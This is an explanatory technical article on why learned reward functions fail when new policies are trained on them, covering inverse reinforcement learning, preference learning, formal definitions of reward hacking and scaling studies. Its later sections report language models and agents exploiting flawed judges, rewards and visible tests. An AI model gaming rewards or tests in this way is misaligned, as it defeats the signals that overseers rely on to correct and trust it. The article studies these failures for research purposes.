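A learned reward can train one policy well and be almost useless for training another. Researchers can test for this by *relearning*, which means freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring that policy by the true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that a method whose rewards fail this test has really learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid.

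### Why the original policy doesn't test the reward

In adversarial imitation learning, the original policy trains on a long sequence of rewards, each of which corrects the mistakes the policy is making at the time. A new policy trains only on the last reward, and it starts with mistakes that the original policy had already stopped making.

Early in GAIL's training on the key-and-door task, D is 0 for pushing against the locked door without the key, so the push earns nothing. Later the learner always fetches the key, and the push disappears from its data. The expert never makes that push either, so nothing in the data now keeps its D at 0. If D for the push drifts up to 0.6 while the network adjusts to other frames, the push earns 0.92, more than the 0.69 for each of the expert's steps.

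The original policy goes straight to the key and never encounters this error, but a new policy that wanders to the door will find it quickly. If a run lasts at most eight actions and the two steps to the door earn nothing, six pushes earn a total of 5.5, compared with 4.2 for the expert's six actions.

Older methods such as maximum entropy IRL train a policy fully on each reward before they change the reward. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL* that this makes retraining part of the method. If pushing at the door were the best behaviour under the current reward, a fully trained policy would learn to do it, and the next reward would penalise it. GAIL and AIRL improve the policy only slightly after each change to the reward, which takes much less training but removes this check on the reward.

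### Loopholes in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents learned nine games from human demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of short clips. In most experiments, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons. The agent and the reward model trained together for 50 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it.

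The new agent, trained on the finished reward model, did not do significantly better than the original on any game, even though a finished model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its score from the reward model kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

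The original agents could also find such loopholes, but during joint training, clips of the bad behaviour soon appeared in the comparisons and the reward model learned to score them lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward, and they recommend collecting feedback throughout training. That advice doesn't help someone who wants a reward that works without further feedback.

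### Retraining on simulated robots

Sapora and colleagues tested rewards learned from demonstrations alone. For each task, they ran an IRL method built on GAIL with 100 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. They then trained a new policy on the final learned reward in the same environment.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policy's true score was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies improved for a while and then levelled off below the expert. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these policies were stuck and would not have recovered with more training.

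These results don't show that every method with small policy updates fails. GAIL's reward is nearly constant when the policy closely matches the expert, so it was not a promising candidate for reuse, and the experiments did not include AIRL.

### Three repairs

Sapora and colleagues call their repaired method IRL++. It makes three main changes:

- **A buffer of past behaviour.** The discriminator trains on runs from all earlier versions of the policy, not just the latest. In the key-and-door example, the push would stay in the data and keep its low reward.
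- **Ensembles.** Five discriminators train alongside five separate learners, and the reward is the average of the five outputs. Different learners visit different states, so the discriminators cover more of the environment between them. Averaging also dilutes an unusually high score that only one discriminator gives.
- **Policy resets.** From time to time, the program replaces a learner with an untrained one, which makes a beginner's mistakes again. The discriminator therefore has to keep giving useful scores to beginners. Resets become less likely as training goes on, so the method starts out close to the older approach of full retraining and ends up close to GAIL.

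With these changes, new policies performed much better if they had enough practice, although training was still slow on Walker and Ant.

Sapora and colleagues measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true reward in the states the learner visited, to find out which changes mattered. Every version in the table used five learners and five discriminators.

| Version | Correlation with the true reward |
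|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 0.14 |
| Ordinary IRL with the buffer | 0.43 |
| Ordinary IRL with resets | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.67 |
| All repairs except the buffer | 0.57 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.25 |

Resets alone produced almost the whole improvement, which supports the idea that ordinary IRL rewards fail because they no longer guide untrained policies. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. But correlation is only a rough measure of reward quality. A shaping term can lower it without changing which policy is best, so the retraining results are more direct evidence.

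### Evolving a shaping term

A new policy can learn from the rewards IRL++ produces, but sometimes only slowly. The IRL objective can't fix this because it gives a reward the same score with or without shaping. Sapora and colleagues therefore keep the learned reward fixed and search separately for a shaping term that speeds up learning. Their full method, EvIL, combines IRL++ with an *evolution strategy*, which improves a network by trying random changes to it.

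1. **Make variants.** The program creates 64 versions of the shaping network, each with small random changes.
2. **Train on each variant.** It trains a new policy from scratch on the learned reward plus each version's shaping term.
3. **Score the training.** Each version's score is the area under the policy's learning curve, so a version scores higher if its policy improves sooner.
4. **Update the network.** The program moves the shaping network towards the changes that scored well and repeats the process for 300 generations.

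This adds up to 19,200 training runs per task, although the program cuts them short. On Hopper and Walker, each run covered the first 20% of normal training, so the search used as much training as 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that on a real robot the search would probably take more training than it saved. They recommend it when the search can run in a simulator that needs little compute and only the final policy has to train in the real world.

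New policies trained with the evolved term matched or beat the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, the new policy scored thousands of points more than a policy trained on the ordinary IRL reward.

Sapora and colleagues also tried the expert's own value estimates as the potential. In theory, the optimal value function is an ideal potential, but these estimates hindered training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid and helped only on Ant. They probably hindered training because they are accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy spends most of its time in other states. The evolved term avoids this problem because the program scores it by how well new policies train with it.

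The search uses the learned reward to draw the learning curves, since the true reward isn't available. If the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour, a good shaping term will only help the new policy reach that behaviour sooner.

### Different bodies and random actions

Sapora and colleagues then tested the rewards under new conditions. In one test, the environment replaced the robot's chosen action with a random one 5% of the time. In a harder test, they changed the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges and averaged the results over ten variants of each robot. The reward and the shaping term came from the original environment, and only the new policy was trained in the changed one.

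Policies trained with EvIL did better than those trained with IRL++ alone, and both did better than behavioural cloning, which got much worse when the robot's body changed. The cloned policy got no training under the new conditions, so its poor results mainly show why a reusable reward is valuable. The comparison between EvIL and IRL++ is better evidence that the shaping term helps.

### A better original policy and a worse reward

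McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations. From each pair of short behaviour segments, a simulated judge usually chose the one with the higher true reward. The results apply to IRL only indirectly, but both methods train a reward network on data that an improving policy collects.

McKinney and colleagues learned rewards for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using 2,000 comparisons for each reward. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, with totals of up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs. When the original policy trained longer, it performed better, but new policies trained on its reward performed worse. The original policy's score was therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward.

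With 8 million steps, most of the segments in the comparisons show good running, whereas with 1 million they range more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a reward learned mostly from good running may distinguish good from very good but give an untrained policy little guidance on how to start. Their experiment doesn't separate this explanation from other possible causes.

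The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world where the agent had to reach a corner. Extra training of the original policy did not clearly harm new policies there, even though the directly measured distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues think the grid leaves little room for a gradual decline, because either the original policy explores too little and learning fails completely, or it becomes optimal for the current reward in every round. In the second case, the original policy already tests the reward as thoroughly as a new one would, as in the older IRL methods.

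### False rewards in an empty room

McKinney and colleagues used a larger grid to show how errors in unvisited states can ruin relearning. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little data from the outer room.

With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. The network sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than anything in the inner room, which can lead a new policy away from the task. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so their scores did not reveal the problem or the improvement.

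A made-up example shows why averaging can help so much. Suppose the inner room has a reward of 1 and the outer room has 200 unvisited cells with a true reward of 0. Each network's errors in those cells are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one network, there is a 99% chance that at least one outer cell has an estimated reward above 1. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.22 and that chance to less than 0.1%.

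Real networks trained on similar data tend to make similar errors, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. In Sapora and colleagues' tests, going from one learner and discriminator to five raised ordinary IRL's correlation with the true reward only from −0.02 to 0.14. Ensembles may be enough when the main problem is scattered false rewards, but they can't replace data on how beginners behave.

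### Rewards that survive retraining

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) reports much better results. Its method also trains a discriminator, but only to measure how the learner differs from the expert. The reward is a separate network, which the method adjusts a little in each round.

Let u(s) be the expert's share of time in state s divided by the learner's share. In one version of f-IRL, each adjustment to the reward network's parameters is proportional to

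cov(Σ u(s), Σ ∇r(s)).

The covariance is over the learner's runs, and each sum covers the states in one run. ∇r(s) is the direction to move the parameters to raise the reward in state s. The adjustment therefore raises the reward along runs that pass through states where the expert spends more time than the learner.

When the learner matches the expert, u is 1 everywhere. The first sum is then the same for every run, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. The network keeps the reward it has already learned, so it doesn't go flat as GAIL's does.

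Ni and colleagues tested relearning on four simulated robots, using one demonstration for each. The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over three versions of f-IRL.

| Task | Maximum entropy IRL, original policy | Maximum entropy IRL, new policy | f-IRL, original policy | f-IRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
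| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The new policies came close to the expert on three tasks and did fairly well on Ant. They performed about as well as the original policies or better, so rewards learned by IRL don't always fail when a new policy is trained on them. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored −0.03 on HalfCheetah, but Ni and colleagues had trouble getting AIRL to work. Its original policy reached only 19% of the expert's return, so this result is little evidence about relearning.

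It isn't clear why these rewards worked for training a new policy when those in Sapora and colleagues' tests did not. Ni and colleagues continued training the same policy for ten episodes per round and then took one small step on the reward, so full retraining in every round can't be the reason. The reward may have changed slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The two teams also used different training algorithms and reward networks, and Sapora and colleagues did not include f-IRL in their comparison.

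A learned reward can also work well in the original environment but less well in a different one. Ni and colleagues trained new policies for an Ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. The f-IRL reward led to a return of 141 and the maximum entropy IRL reward to 146, both less than half the 316 achieved with the true reward. The learned rewards were still useful, since a policy copied from the healthy robot scored −30.

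### Rewards extracted from language models

A researcher can also treat a fine-tuned language model as the expert and try to recover the reward used to train it. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models they had fine-tuned to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the fine-tuned model and one from the original, and learned a reward that scores the fine-tuned model's answers higher.

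Many different rewards can rank the easy pairs correctly, so these pairs do little to narrow down which reward is right. *Failure-aware IRL* gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A separate part of the reward model trains only on these pairs and must meet a stricter standard, such as a wider gap between the two scores. The version that needs no toxicity labels starts by treating 20% of the pairs as failures and gradually lowers this share to zero.

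For the relearning test, Patel and colleagues fine-tuned an original model with 360 million parameters on the extracted rewards. About 6% of its answers were toxic after training with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. The failure-aware reward closed about three-fifths of the gap between the other two.

Results on other measures were less consistent. A version that used no toxicity labels classified answers best of all the versions, but its reward was farther from the true reward (a distance of 0.82) than that of the ordinary method it extends (0.71). The paper reports in its text that the label-free version had the smallest distance, which contradicts its table.

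Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter standard leaves fewer rewards that fit the data, but this doesn't guarantee that the remaining rewards are closer to the true one. If the fine-tuned model gives the more toxic answer in a pair, extra weight on that pair pushes the reward in the wrong direction. In a further test, the method had no advantage when few pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a harmless one. The experiments cover only one main task and models with at most 410 million parameters.

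*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test called forward verification. The researchers train a reward to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answer from several answers by the original model, then train a new policy on that reward. In head-to-head comparisons with the fine-tuned models, the new policies' win rates were within two percentage points of 50%.

Beigi and colleagues want to detect when fine-tuning has taught a model to exploit flaws in its reward, for instance by writing needlessly long answers. A faithful reconstruction of that reward should reproduce these flaws, so passing the test means that the reconstructed reward explains the expert's behaviour, even if that behaviour is bad.

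### How common the test has become

McKinney and colleagues called for more evaluations based on retraining, and some recent studies have used them. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) made retraining one of three standard tests in *Does Latent Context Help?*, a study of Arctic shipping. They learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers, froze each reward and trained new agents with it to steer to a destination. They also scored how well each method predicted the ships' next moves, with scores closer to zero being better.

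| Source of the reward | Prediction score | New agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Simplified AIRL | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| Simplified AIRL with adjustments for each ship | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| AIRL in its original form | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| Earlier program with adjustments for each ship | −1.29 | 35.0% |
| GAIL's discriminator | −1.38 | 61.7% |

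An agent that moved at random reached the goal 8.9% of the time. The earlier program predicted the ships' moves best, but new agents trained on its reward were unreliable, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between runs. Testing a learned reward therefore requires training new agents on it, even when the program that learned it predicts moves well.

The original policy was also misleading in another case, where it made a useful reward look bad. With simplified AIRL and adjustments for each ship, the policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal in 4.2% of episodes, while new agents trained on the same reward reached it in 59.2%.

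The results for maximum entropy IRL are harder to reconcile with Sapora and colleagues' argument, because this method solves the policy problem fully in each round. Its reward gave the most realistic routes when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed them with the method's own planning procedure. But new agents trained on this reward learned to loiter in high-reward areas. Their success rate peaked at 38.5% and fell to 17.5% with more training, possibly because the planning procedure assumes a ship that chooses partly at random and has a fixed number of steps, while the new agents used a standard algorithm and discounted rewards. The linear reward may also have been too simple, so this isn't a clean test of full retraining.

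GAIL's discriminator trained new agents surprisingly well, probably because its own training had stopped short of a perfect match.

Researchers also routinely train new policies on reward models that score videos of robots, such as those Luo and colleagues tested. Developers train these models in advance, so every policy trained on them is new. Researchers still don't always run this test on other learned rewards. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports how well policies perform with its learned rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two harder tasks, pushing an object and handling a pen with a robot hand, it reports only whether the reward distinguishes good runs from bad ones. This check can miss loopholes that appear only when a policy is trained to maximise the reward.

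Other recent work tries to make rewards transferable from the start. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses two sources of error when a learned reward is reused in a new environment: limited demonstrations in the old environment and limited data about how the new one works. It compares the usual approach, which fixes the reward before training the new policy, with one that couples the two estimates.

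*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. Demonstrations from several environments rule out rewards that would fit the expert's behaviour in just one. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations in those that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The paper proves a guarantee for transfer to any environment dynamics, and in its experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

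## What these failures show about proxy objectives

A reward learned from demonstrations measures how closely a run resembles the expert's. The designer wants the task done and uses resemblance as a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The proxy can fail because the highest-scoring policy doesn't do the task, because the highest-scoring policy does the task but the learner gets stuck on a worse one, or because the scores carry too little information to learn from.

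Invented scores for the key-and-door task show the difference. Suppose the learner usually pushes against the locked door, but occasionally fetches the key by chance and then gets lost.

| Fault | Pushes at the door | Fetches the key, then gets lost | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong best policy | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Trap | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Too little information | 3 | 3 | 10 |

If the reward's best policy is wrong, even a perfect learner would push at the door. In a trap, completing the task scores highest, but fetching the key lowers the learner's score until it can also do the rest of the task. When the reward provides too little information, fetching the key does not change the score, so training gives the learner no incentive to do it more often.

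### Telling the faults apart

A designer can start by scoring both the expert's runs and the learner's under the learned reward. If the learner's failed runs score higher, the reward ranks a failure above a success, and its best policy is probably wrong. If the expert's runs score higher, someone has to watch the learner's attempts and sort them by how far they got. If the attempts that got further score lower, that suggests a trap in which making progress reduces the learner's reward. If the scores are nearly equal, that suggests the reward gives the learner too little information to improve.

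The scores must be the totals that the learner maximises, with the same discounting and the same treatment of episode endings. The expert's runs should also be kept out of the discriminator's training, because Żołna and colleagues' discriminator classified its training demonstrations correctly but labelled new expert demonstrations as the learner's.

| Case from the earlier sections | Fault | Observation that identifies it |
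|---|---|---|
| Going back and forth under GAIL's reward | Wrong best policy | The detour's total is higher than the expert's |
| Jumping into the pit under log D | Wrong best policy | The jump loses less than the expert's whole route |
| New agents exploiting frozen rewards in Atari games | Wrong best policy | The learned score rises while the game score collapses |
| Sweeping the basketball away | Trap | Complete success scores highest, but failed grasps score below sweeping |
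| Leaving the plug out under a capped reward | Trap | The expert's run scores highest, but lining up costs the learner more than pushing earns |
| Spare blocks next to the cube | Too little information | The learner's good and bad attempts score about the same |
| A critic that always declares a tie | Too little information | Every answer gets the same reward |
| One rewarded leaf among a million | Too little information | Every attempt scores zero, but a learner that starts next to the leaf finds it at once |

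Some cases have two faults. Robometer's reward barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one, so it provided little information. It also encouraged opening the wrong drawer, as a reward with a wrong best policy would.

Comparing the learner's score with the expert's can also mislead. A learner may outscore the expert because it has found a better way to do the task, so someone has to check whether the high-scoring runs succeed. And even if the expert outscores everything the learner has tried, a failing behaviour it hasn't tried might still score higher. Training a new policy on the frozen reward is a stronger test for such failures.

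Identifying the fault matters because different faults need different remedies. A smaller gamma got the basketball robot out of its trap, but it would not fix a critic that always returns a tie. Longer training may eventually overcome a weak signal, but if the policy that maximises the learned reward is the wrong one, longer training makes exploitation more likely.

### Which failures count as reward hacking

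*Reward hacking* means raising a proxy reward in a way that harms performance on the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, a change from π to π′ raises the return under the proxy but lowers the true return.

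"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is hackable only if the robot can act at random. In that case, cleaning only the attic, on half of its runs, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

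Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policies considered include all small changes to some policy's action probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all of those policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because return is a weighted sum of occupancies, so if two rewards weight the occupancies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

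By this definition, all the cases in the table with a wrong best policy are hackable, and so are many traps. In the basketball example, a robot that grasps the ball every time and completes half of its attempts has an average learned return of −2.75, compared with −2.2 for sweeping. Switching to sweeping raises the learned return but lowers the success rate from 50% to zero, even though complete success has the highest learned return.

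Several other cases are failures of optimisation and don't meet the definition. They show that an unhackable reward can be useless for training. A reward that is the same everywhere is unhackable because no change of policy can raise it. The reward for the single leaf was the true reward. The misleading potential in the corridor left the ranking of policies unchanged, but it kept a short-sighted learner at the wall.

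The definition is also very broad. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that requiring a proxy to be unhackable is arguably too strict, since a learner may never encounter the two policies that make it hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a narrower definition. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Reward hacking then occurs when the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

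GAIL's three-state example also meets this definition when the base policy is the learner that makes one detour. Without discounting, the discriminator's reward has a correlation of about 0.70 with a true reward of one point for reaching the goal. But if the discriminator's reward stays fixed, the best policy under it goes back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal. The basketball trap doesn't meet the definition, because the best policy under its reward completes the task.

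### Leaving something out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something the designer cares about. In its model, the designer values several attributes of the world, a physical limit forces trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some of them. If optimising the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

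Suppose a robot's speed x and care y must satisfy eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and its owner values x + y. The best choice is x = 0 and y = 0, with a value of 0. If the proxy counts only speed, lowering care from 0 to −2 allows speed to rise to 0.62, for a true value of −1.38. Lowering care to −10 raises speed only to 0.69, but the true value falls to −9.31. A robot that maximises speed will keep lowering care, however small the gain in speed.

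Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition can hold because each further improvement in one attribute requires a larger sacrifice of another, as in the example. The second would fail if the robot's care could never drop below −1, since the loss would then be limited.

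The stick task from the section on matching movements resembles this model, because skipping the grip gave the robot more time near the goal. But an omitted attribute doesn't have to get worse if nothing trades off against it. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser eventually reaches the highest proxy score, so it can't explain why training stalls.

One proposed remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. If the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot doesn't waste resources or change things too fast, each step is an improvement. Adversarial imitation learning gets some of the same protection by updating its reward, until the designer freezes that reward.

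### Wrong assumptions about the expert

A learned reward can also be wrong because the method uses an incorrect model of the expert. IRL needs a model of how the expert's goals produce its actions, such as the assumption that it nearly always acts in its own best interest. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe errors about what the expert can do, what it knows and what it plans. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a method that assumes the person knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk.

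In another simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious but valuable task and puts it off until the last day. By the sixth day, a method that assumes nearly rational behaviour assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second method, which allows that she may give too much weight to the present, never assigns this a high probability.

Predictive accuracy may not reveal such errors. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of the plan could predict fewer actions correctly. The plug example had the same problem, since only one frame in a hundred showed whether the robot did the task.

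More data wouldn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but it may still be false.

### How much a small error matters

Two mathematical studies reach different conclusions about how sensitive IRL is to such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in a learned reward from 0 to 1, where 0 means the reward ranks all policies correctly. It proves that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward error close to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or workings of the environment can lead to a reward error of at least 0.5. A wrong assumption about how randomly the expert acts is harmless in the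 standard models.

Opposite rewards can produce similar behaviour. Suppose the expert follows the maximum entropy model and one of two actions earns 0.01 more reward than the other. The expert picks the better action 50.25% of the time. If the rewards were swapped, it would pick that same action 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed policy is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

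The result on discounting relies on reward shaping. Suppose an agent can enter a room and stay there, and the true reward includes a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 in that room and a gamma of 0.99. The term adds 990 points on entry and subtracts 10 at each later step in the room. For an expert with a gamma of 0.99, the discounted losses add up to 990, so the term doesn't affect its choices. With a gamma of 0.98, they add up to only 490, so entering is worth 500 points. If the term's sign is reversed, entering loses 500 points instead. The expert behaves the same way with the term, with its sign reversed, or without it, so someone who assumes a gamma of 0.98 can't learn from that behaviour whether the room is good, bad or neutral.

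Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model of the human ruins the learned reward, but they argue that it is unlikely in practice because the error affects exactly the recorded actions. Under further assumptions, they prove that

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the human.

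The model's error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c measures how strongly the human's behaviour responds to the reward. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the average squared parameter error is at most 0.04, so a typical parameter error is at most 0.2.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best and that c is greater than zero. This excludes the shaping example, since a term with no effect on behaviour would make c zero. They also average the model's error over the situations the human visits and measure distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate look for the worst case and measure how differently two rewards rank policies. They object that many rewards usually fit the data equally well, and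 that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders.

Even when the assumptions hold, the favourable bound can be too loose to help. For discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, four actions and rewards of at most 1, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the model error to 400, whereas a model that gives a 50% chance to an action the human always takes has an error of about 0.7.

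Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds and a simulated lunar landing, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the learned reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model gradually towards that policy, the error in the learned reward shrank. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. A neural network that can represent many different rewards is closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe, unless the designer restricts it. Skalse and Abate's result also matters less to someone who wants only a working policy, since a wrong account of the expert's goals can still produce good imitation.

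### What changes with a stronger learner

Most of the failures in the earlier sections involved simulated robots and small networks. Stronger systems might get past stalled training but be better at exploiting a wrong reward, and the cases give some support to this. A robot that could already carry the ball to the basket would have no reason to sweep it away, while an agent that planned further ahead would be more likely to discover the loop that GAIL rewards.

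A stronger learner can make a weak signal useful because it finds good behaviour more often. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that with a suitable reward the training time is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of a good answer. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers this upper bound by a factor of 100. But no learner can improve from a constant reward, and a reward can become less informative as the learner gets stronger. For example, a reward that only separates fluent text from broken text gives no training signal to a model that always writes fluently.

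Evidence is mixed on whether stronger learners exploit wrong rewards more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed, hand-written rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Five led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its network grew. In one task, the true goal was short journeys but the proxy was average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the car stuck.

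In the Atari game, by contrast, larger networks flew better and also earned more true points. The proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents, though, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start. Greater capability therefore made both good performance and exploitation possible, and which one prevailed depended on the reward.

Recent work on language models shows a similar division. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that a learned judge would prefer. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes, supplied the reference score. With a judge that wrote out its reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest reference score, but its score began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones peaked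 near the end of training. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger models kept reaching higher scores without the early decline.

The two kinds of judge also had different training, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The reference score is itself a proxy, and in one setting 94% of the outputs from the highest-scoring version began with the same line. A different judge compared stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those produced after training with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm an advantage.

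*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result between these two. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained to answer medical questions using a weak judge's scores, and a panel of three stronger models checked the answers. The panel rated the larger models' answers higher, but the share of newly credited points that it rejected, a sign of exploitation, grew at about the same rate for all three sizes.

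Studies of programming and other tasks disagree too, although their proxies are often tests rather than learned rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models have a smaller gap between their performance on visible tests and on hidden tests of the same program, but the gap never disappears. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that reward hacking appears only above a certain model size in one environment, and the paper's measure of hacking rises from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion.

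Training may matter more than model size. In a comparison cited by the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey draws no general conclusion about size from differences between models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the true reward at first rises roughly with √K, where K is the KL divergence of the trained model from its starting point. Quadrupling K therefore roughly doubles the gain, but beyond some value of K the true reward falls. The paper notes that this turning point must depend on how many human comparisons were used to learn the reward.

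Conclusions drawn from simulated robots therefore apply only partly to stronger systems. The same faults occur in language models, and greater ability often helps a learner cope with a weak signal. But a stronger learner doesn't always exploit a wrong reward more, since it may also be better at the real task. Improvements in the judge can also offset improvements in the learner. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a 4-billion-parameter policy got its best results with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it trained the policy, since a version with 79.2% accuracy did better than a later version with 82.3%.

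### Engineering faults or a general problem

On one view, these failures are engineering faults, and many already have repairs. An absorbing state corrects much of the bias from episode endings, constraining sets remove misleading details, and policy resets make rewards more reusable. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more general remedy: they keep the policy close to the base policy and prove that this can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The policy needs less restriction when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

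They use the χ² divergence to restrict occupancies, instead of comparing only the probabilities of actions. This divergence heavily penalises time spent in states that the base policy rarely visits, where nobody has checked the proxy. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in a state and the new policy spends 10% there, the state adds 0.1²/0.001, or 10, to the χ² divergence, but only 0.46 to the KL divergence. In their experiments, restricting occupancies gave better true performance than restricting action probabilities in every environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the proxy, and proves that the best policy under the corrected proxy does at least as well as the base policy.

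On the other view, the faults are instances of a general problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which can't cover every situation in advance, and argues that designers should plan for a permanent gap between the reward and what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising a compressed version of human goals. The theorem about hackable rewards supports this view, but a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues recommend that designers treat rewards from IRL as aids for training a policy and test the policy before using it.

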